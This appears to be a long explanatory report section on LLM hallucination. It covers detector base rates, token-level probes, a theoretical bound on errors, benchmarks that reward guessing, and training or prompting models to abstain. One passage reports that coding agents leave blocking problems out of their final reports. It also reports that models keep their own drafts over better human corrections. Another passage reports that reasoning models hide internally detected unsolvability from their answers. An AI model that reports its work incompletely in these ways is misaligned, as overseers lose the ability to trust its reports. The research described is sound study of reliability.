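In Sedoc and colleagues' test, the verifier caught the 8 consistent errors but also failed to accept 27 correct answers on which all eight samples agreed. Only 8 of the 35 unanimous answers it did not accept, or 23%, were wrong. That share gets smaller as models become more accurate.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and is right 99% of the time, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 9 of the 10 wrong answers but also 99 of the 990 right ones, so only 9 of the 108 flagged answers are wrong. The 892 unflagged answers include one error. The table shows the same detector with models of different accuracy.

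| Model accuracy | Errors | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are real | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% | 0.01% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. A user who saw only the AUROC could not tell whether most flagged answers would be wrong. When the model is 99% accurate, half the flagged answers would be wrong only if the detector flagged no more than about 0.9% of right answers.

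A detector can be useful even if most of its flags are false. If the model is 99% accurate, a person has to check on average 12 flagged answers to find one error, compared with 100 answers picked at random. Checking 12 answers is worthwhile if the error is a wrong drug dose, but may not be if it is a wrong film date. People may also check less carefully after a run of false alarms, and would then miss some of the errors the detector flags.

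The calculation also assumes that the detector catches 90% of every kind of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* points out that as models express doubt more often, most of the errors that remain are confident ones. Suppose six of the ten errors are consistent, and a detector based on sampling flags those no more often than it flags right answers. It will then catch 90% of the other four and 10% of the six, or about 4.2 errors, leaving nearly six among the unflagged answers instead of one.

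Flagging an answer only when two detectors both flag it may reduce false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and each detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the right answers, then both will flag about 18 answers, 8 of them wrong, provided the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. But if they wrongly flag the same right answers, using two will leave nearly as many false alarms as using one. *Grounding Probes* notes that researchers usually test different families of detectors separately, so nobody has measured how far their mistakes overlap.

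### Long answers

A long answer gives a model more chances to be wrong and a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 50 details in an answer has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer has only a 61% chance of being free of errors. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of right details will put about five false flags in each answer, and only one in 200 fully correct answers will have no flags.

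Most methods examine each claim separately, because a single flag on the whole answer would not show the reader what to check. Farquhar and colleagues tested this approach on 150 factual claims from biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but a long text needs hundreds of extra model calls.

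Probes need much less computation for this. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as a model writes it and can immediately flag an invented name, date or citation. To get training labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each of these details and mark whether it found support.

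On long answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the best probe caught 72% of unsupported details while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones. Semantic entropy caught 39% at the same false alarm rate. If 5 of the 50 details in an answer are wrong, the probe will on average flag about eight details, of which three or four are actual errors, and miss one or two errors.

The labels contain errors too, so these rates are approximate. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude's labels caught 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as unsupported. The probes target details that are wrong in themselves, so they may miss a sentence in which every name is real but the relationship is false, such as one that credits a discovery to the wrong scientist.

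Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop a model mid-answer and have it abstain. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, a loss they consider impractical. Highlighting doubtful details for the reader would at least keep the correct answers.

### Agents that report on their own work

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Its final report may contain no false claims but still mislead by leaving out something that went wrong. A detector that checks each claim in the report cannot catch this kind of omission.

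OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as good at acting cautiously and communicating transparently. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its newer models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

An agent's tool logs can provide evidence that does not depend on what the agent reports. If the agent tries to open a missing file, for example, the log will usually contain an error message. A program can list these messages, and a person or a second model can check whether the report mentions the ones that mattered. Many failed commands are harmless because the agent fixes the problem on the next try, so flagging every one would produce mostly false alarms. The method also misses problems that cause no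 error message, as when an agent can't find the data it needs and makes up plausible figures.

Asking the agent to review its own work is cheaper but less reliable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent choosing between its own draft and a person's correction may therefore keep its draft even when the correction is better.

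Sedoc and colleagues saw a similar weakness when one model played both prover and verifier in a single response. It accepted every answer until they required it to raise at least one challenge. The answers it then accepted were only 14 points more accurate than the rest, compared with 29 points when Haiku raised the challenges under the same rule.

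## Why do language models guess when they are unsure?

Detectors would have fewer errors to find if models said "I don't know" more often. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked for context.

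Kalai and colleagues explain this guessing in two steps. Learning to predict text leaves a model prone to errors about facts that follow no pattern. Later training does not remove the habit of guessing, because developers compare models using scores that reward it.

### Facts with no pattern

Spelling follows rules that recur in millions of sentences, so a model can spell a word it has rarely seen. But no rule predicts a person's birthday, so if the training text never gives it, a model that guesses has one chance in 365 of being right.

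Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face such gaps using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If you removed one of the 1,000 statements at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest didn't include that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the text.

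A model that has only learned to imitate text will state a person's birthday about as often as the text does. If writers nearly always give a date, the model will too, and the date will almost always be wrong for a birthday it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because each capital appears many times.

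The exact result has some correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are the only answer to their question, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration and is usually small after training on text. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.0% with 100 million examples but only 7.7% with one million. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for a very large training set. The minimum is also close to the best achievable, because Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above s when N is large.

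### Why writing true statements is hard

The proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Kalai and colleagues turn any language model into a judge of whether statements are valid:

1. Mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of false ones, picked at random from all E plausible falsehoods.
2. Find the probability that the model would write each statement.
3. Call the statement valid if that probability is above 1/E, and invalid otherwise.

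They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of possible valid statements. Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that scores above the cutoff and the share of real text that does. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large difference could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

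The factor of 2 comes from the even mix of true and false statements in the test. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model wrongly classifies one as valid, it must generate that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the falsehood's share of the test. The model can also wrongly classify a true statement as invalid. When δ is small, the model puts about as much of its output below the cutoff as real text does. True statements below the cutoff can make up at most V/E of the model's total output, so the rest of the output below the cutoff must be false.

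The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as in the case of a single unknown birthday. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, so its error rate in judging is 50%. By the theorem, its error rate in writing is at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

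A model can still avoid hallucinating. One that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like real text, so δ is large and the bound is very weak. Kalai and colleagues expect a good chatbot to be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore explains where a base model's errors come from, but not why they remain after chat training.

### Scores that reward guessing

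Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Whatever a model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave almost no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user scores 3 or 4, but a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

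Tests of two OpenAI models show how accuracy can mislead. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, first as written and then with a note telling the model to make its best guess because only right answers earned credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
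| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the questions as written, but it also makes nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini did slightly better when both models had to guess, so its lower accuracy came from caution rather than from knowing less. Having to guess gave GPT-5-mini about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

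### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old way to discourage guessing, but a model can't adapt to a penalty it doesn't know about. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring in each question. A question might say that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The same question can appear with different penalties to test whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

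They tried this in early 2026 on SimpleQA with four leading models and a simple technique for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the results without any stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
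|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check prevented between two and four errors for each right answer it lost. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it, because accuracy fell for every model.

The next table shows net scores when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. The researchers either applied this penalty without telling the model or stated it in the question, using an equivalent wording that gives half credit for abstaining.

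| Model | Unstated | Unstated, with check | Stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check improves every model's score whether or not the question states the penalty, so a hidden penalty would be enough to make developers want the check. Stating the penalty changes what the model does even without the check, and Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 this way.

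Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helped when the question included a rule that errors carried no penalty. But for that condition they replaced it with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. The result shows that a system can switch between caution and guessing when given the scoring rule, but not that the same cautious procedure does better under both scoring rules.

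Telling the models the penalty was not enough when the penalty was high. They abstained more often, but when a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a right answer gained, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering. They were too confident to apply the threshold rule well. Training might change that, since they may not have been trained to respond to a stated penalty.

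### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark in November 2025 that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt states that admitting not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer, but does not state a penalty.

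A second model sorts the answers into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coke made from coal, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "25" counts as partly right and "28.0" as wrong. The benchmark then reports accuracy and two other measures:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

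The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't get right. It is easy to confuse with selective risk, the error rate among the answers a model gives. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right. It answered 26% of the other 84% wrongly, or about 22% of all questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

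The table compares four models at launch with the leader in December 2026. Its figures are taken or calculated from Jackson and colleagues, the launch announcement (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 2025) and the current results (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The selective risk leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Selective risk |
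|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 | 46% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 13% |

Only three of the 36 models tested for the launch paper scored above zero. The December scores are not directly comparable with those, because version 1.1 of the benchmark, from October 2026, removed questions that no longer separated strong models. Most models score lower on version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, than on the original, so an easier test does not explain the rise in the leading scores.

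### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can raise its net score either by knowing more or by guessing less when it doesn't know. With the net score written as a share instead of a number out of 100, the two contributions are easy to separate:

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Claude Fable 5.2 leads because it can answer more questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, it gets 79 right and about 12 wrong, so it gives a wrong answer to roughly 57% of the 21 it does not get right. For the leader at launch, that share was 48%. The questions have changed since then, but these figures don't suggest that the newer leader is more likely to abstain when it lacks the right answer. Its answers are still much more reliable, because it lacks the right answer less often.

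Google's models first improved in accuracy, then in how often they guessed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous best, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, while Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for both models, 56% and 55%. By the formula above, the lower hallucination rate alone adds about 17 points to the net score.

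The lowest hallucination rate in December 2026 was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes its rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which implies that Carbon's accuracy is at least 45%. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2, so Carbon's net score cannot be above 64 and, with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, its accuracy can be at most about 66%.

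Out of 100 questions, Carbon therefore gives between 13 and 34 fewer right answers than Fable, but only one or two wrong answers instead of 12. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. Carbon is the better choice if an error does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good, assuming Carbon's accuracy is 66%, or more than about 3.5 times as much if its accuracy is 45%.

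Carbon's accuracy may differ partly because it has learned fewer of the answers, and not only because it declines to answer more often. Telling it to guess on the same questions would separate the two effects, as it did for GPT-5-mini. If Carbon's extra guesses were right about one time in ten, as GPT-5-mini's were, guessing would add only three to five right answers per 100 questions.

### What the scores get wrong

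A model that never answers gets a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation and suggest taking off half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25, well ahead of one that never answers. But the original ranking makes sense if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, because people are then better off with no answers than with a model that is wrong more often than right.

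The hallucination rate has a more serious flaw, because a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%. In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A small model's low rate may be legitimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answers are. But a low rate doesn't show how many questions a model can answer.

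The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to five of the nine questions in every 100 that it gets neither right nor wrong. It would then have 84 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%, because the wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its net score would correctly rise from 67 to 72.

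This quirk affects Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, the improved Fable would lose about 0.4 points for learning five more answers. Using the net score instead would avoid this.

Both measures also handle hedged answers crudely. The grading instructions include a question about who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns. The sample reply is that the model does not know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, yet the reply counts as not attempted. A reader with a search engine would find that reply much more useful than "I don't know".

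### How much do incentives explain?

Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but they do not show that those scores caused developers to train models that guess. Results from the launch of the AA-Omniscience benchmark suggest that developers had some choice. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same accuracy leaderboards, yet Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%.

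Google's recent models fit the incentive account better. Gemini 3 Pro did badly on a public measure of hallucination, and its successors did much better. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's higher index score partly to fewer hallucinations. The timing suggests that the public measure may have prompted the improvement, but Google may instead have been responding to customers or have found a better training method for other reasons.

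The statistical half of the account also has gaps. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, in other works' references and on their writers' web pages, so few should count as facts seen only once. Yet language models often invent citations. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is only a minimum, and that a neural network may store titles badly even when it has seen them often. That is plausible, but then the share of facts seen once does not predict one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

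Rewarding abstention also does not help when a model is confidently wrong. If a model gives the same false answer every time, like the one that took a footballer for a baseball player, and is fully confident in it, no penalty for errors gives it a reason to abstain. Better incentives can reduce guessing only when the model can detect its own uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. People expect more care when they ask for the maximum dose of a medicine than when they ask when a film came out, even if they don't say so. A test of whether a model can infer how much care a question needs would leave the penalty out of the prompt and penalize a wrong dose more than a wrong release date, but someone would first have to decide how much more.

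## Can models be trained to recognise and admit their limits?

Developers can penalise a model's errors in training as well as in tests. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually get 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This encourages guessing, just as accuracy tests do.

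### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence with each answer and add a second term to the score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The first term, c, rewards a right answer. The second, (q − c)², is the Brier score for that answer, a penalty that grows as the confidence gets further from the outcome.

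| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the reward averages p² − (q − p)². The model therefore gets the highest average reward, p², by stating q = p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then averages 0.36 and one with a 30% chance averages 0.09, so the model gains nothing by choosing the answer less likely to be right.

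The Brier term would not work alone. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average. Adding c fixes this, but only because the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the 60% answer would average −0.07 even with c added, so the deliberately wrong answer would still score higher, at 0.

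Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 37 points, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by always reporting 100% confidence. Training with the confidence term gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 3 points.

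Most of that improvement came from the reward. When the researchers instead prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 37 points to 34. The improvement in ranking was less impressive. The new stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, lower than the 0.72 for the token probabilities of the correctness-trained model's answers, even though those probabilities were badly calibrated.

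### Rewarding the ranking

If the aim is for a model to choose well which answers to withhold, developers can reward it directly for ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort a batch of answers by stated confidence and weight each one by its position. The model gains that weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. In a batch of five, the weights from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28.

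The weights come from the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). An error in the most confident answer raises the selective risk at every level of coverage, while an error in the least confident one raises it only when the model answers everything. Luo and colleagues ranked 1,536 answers at a time, 32 to each of 48 questions. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA.

| Reward in training | ECE (points) | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage |
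|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57 | 60% | 46.0% |
| Correctness | 56 | 56% | 45.5% |
| Correctness and calibration | 5 | 51% | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 24 | 44% | 66.0% |

The ranking reward gave much worse calibration than the calibration reward but much better selection. To check whether differences in accuracy explained this, Luo and colleagues looked only at questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. On these questions, the model trained on ranking stated an average confidence of 89% when right and 52% when wrong, compared with 45% and 39% for the model trained on calibration.

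### Learning when to abstain

A model can also learn to decide for itself whether to answer or write "I don't know". In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a reward that depends on a confidence threshold t stated in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − t, so the model should answer when p is above t, as in Chow's rule.

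They trained four variants of this policy, three times each, with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested them at 65% and 85%. They also trained a selector, a separate copy of the model that estimates how likely the original model's answer is to be right and withholds the answer if the estimate is too low. The table gives averages over both test thresholds on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. A model that always abstained would score zero.

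| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of the four learned policies | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Original model's P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

The learned policies were far more cautious than the prompted model, but changing the threshold hardly affected them. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the best policy's coverage by only two percentage points. Terven and colleagues point to a weakness in the training method that may contribute. The method compares each response with others to the same question. If all eight responses attempt an answer, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison provides no information about when to abstain.

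The comparison was uneven because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the policies from 504. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* offers a closer comparison, using TruthRL, a training method that scores right answers +1, abstentions 0 and errors −1. Across nine pairs of model and question set, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer were ones the original model got wrong. Filtering the original model's answers by semantic entropy, without any training, gave 84.6% at the same coverage. TruthRL had a lower error rate, but this was because its training had improved its answers.

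The paper therefore proposes training the model for accuracy alone and using a probe to decide when it should abstain. At matched coverage, this method's selective risk averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but a developer can change how often the model abstains at any time by moving the probe's threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

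### Prompting without training

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompts that ask for a confidence score, state payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and add five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." They tested this on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess to see how many right answers it had withheld.

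| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44.4% | 99.9% |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 70.4% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96.3% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
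| | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

I-CALM makes models more selective, but they do not follow the stated payoffs. Under those payoffs, answering beats abstaining only above 70% confidence, so no more than 30% of the answers given should be wrong. All three models exceeded that limit, and each would have scored higher by never answering. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's penalty for errors from 1 to 100, which should have restricted it to answers it was more than 99% sure of, but its selective risk (the share of given answers that were wrong) rose from 41.8% to 42.5%.

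The payoffs work more as a general push towards caution than as a rule the model applies. For GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56.4% gave a selective risk of 32.3%, lower than I-CALM's. I-CALM did better than this ranking method on the other two models, by less than one percentage point for Gemini and nearly six for Llama.

### Right answers lost to caution

When allowed to say "I don't know", the Llama model did so almost every time and withheld more than 99% of its right answers. That is too cautious to be useful, but GPT-5 mini's results are harder to judge. Per 100 questions, permission to abstain led to about 14 fewer right answers and 14 fewer wrong ones than I-CALM. The more cautious prompt is therefore better for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

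The same calculation applies to training. Per 100 TriviaQA questions, Terven and colleagues' prompted model gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones, while the version with a selector gave 26 right and 4 wrong. The selector therefore removed 19 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong drug dose obviously does that much harm, but a wrong answer may not when someone is brainstorming with a search engine open.

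A model that has learned one level of caution cannot suit users who need different levels. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* cites studies in which models trained to abstain ended up with a narrow, conservative range of coverage (the share of questions they answer), regardless of the training incentives.

### Questions that should not be answered as asked

The TriviaQA and PopQA questions all have an answer, but real questions may leave out necessary information or assume something false. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The person asks how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight, so a good reply asks for it.

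Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions of this general kind. Some lack context or leave unclear what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question in standard problems. A reply counts as abstaining if it expresses doubt, asks for the missing fact or points out the false premise.

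Larger models in the Llama family were almost no better than smaller ones at abstaining (declining to answer). Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from, and they did worse even on mathematics. The reasoning models often invented facts that were missing from the question. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. A prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both the reasoning and chat models.

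These results come from models from 2024 and early 2025, and the program that judged the replies agreed with people only 88% of the time, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But the researchers suspect that the cause is how models are trained, which is still relevant. They measured abstention after each stage of training in one open series of models. Training on example responses and preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, but not for those with missing context. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention. If every training problem has a solution, a model is never rewarded for recognising an unsolvable one.

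The reasoning models' written working often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but leave this out of their answers. This failure is encouraging because training would only have to connect an existing signal to what the model writes. A calibration reward is a partial fix. It would push a model towards low confidence in any dose for the dog, but it would give no extra reward for asking what the dog weighs.

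### What ten models learned about themselves

Confident errors are a harder case, because the model may have no internal signal of the error to draw on. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined what ten small open models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. The models made each prediction before answering, so that it would reflect whether they knew the answer, not whether they could check one.

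The multiple-choice questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Yax and colleagues used four-option and ten-option versions of the academic and arithmetic questions, which made five sets in all. They kept whole topics out of training, such as ophthalmology, and tested the models on those. For each question they calculated two quantities:

- **Accuracy** is the probability the model gives to the right option.
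- **Output consistency** is how concentrated the model's probabilities are, from 0 if all options are equally likely to 1 if one option has all the probability.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

Yax and colleagues then adjusted each model, and fitted a probe to its final layer, to predict accuracy. On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. (The earlier figure used percentages the models stated in words, so part of the change may come from the switch to a probe.)

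On medical questions, however, one Qwen model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was often high when it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions. Most of the models' confidence also correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on academic subjects and medicine. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and the Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

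The likely reason is that the held-out arithmetic was close to the training questions. The models had practised multiplying by two-digit and three-digit numbers, and the test used one-digit numbers. Ophthalmology is much less like the rest of medicine. Several further results support this explanation:

- Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic, but followed consistency on medicine and academic subjects.
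- Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency, and away from accuracy, as questions became less similar to the training data.
- Models learned to follow consistency early in training. On academic subjects and medicine, they learned to follow accuracy only later, and only for the training questions themselves.

Yax and colleagues also considered whether the probe was simply detecting consistency from the model's output, which comes from the same final layer the probe used. They repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy on arithmetic.

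When a model makes a confident error, its answers are consistent but wrong. If it can judge them only by their consistency, it will give the error the same confidence as an equally consistent right answer, so no confidence threshold can separate the two. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that such errors may therefore be undetectable from within the model.

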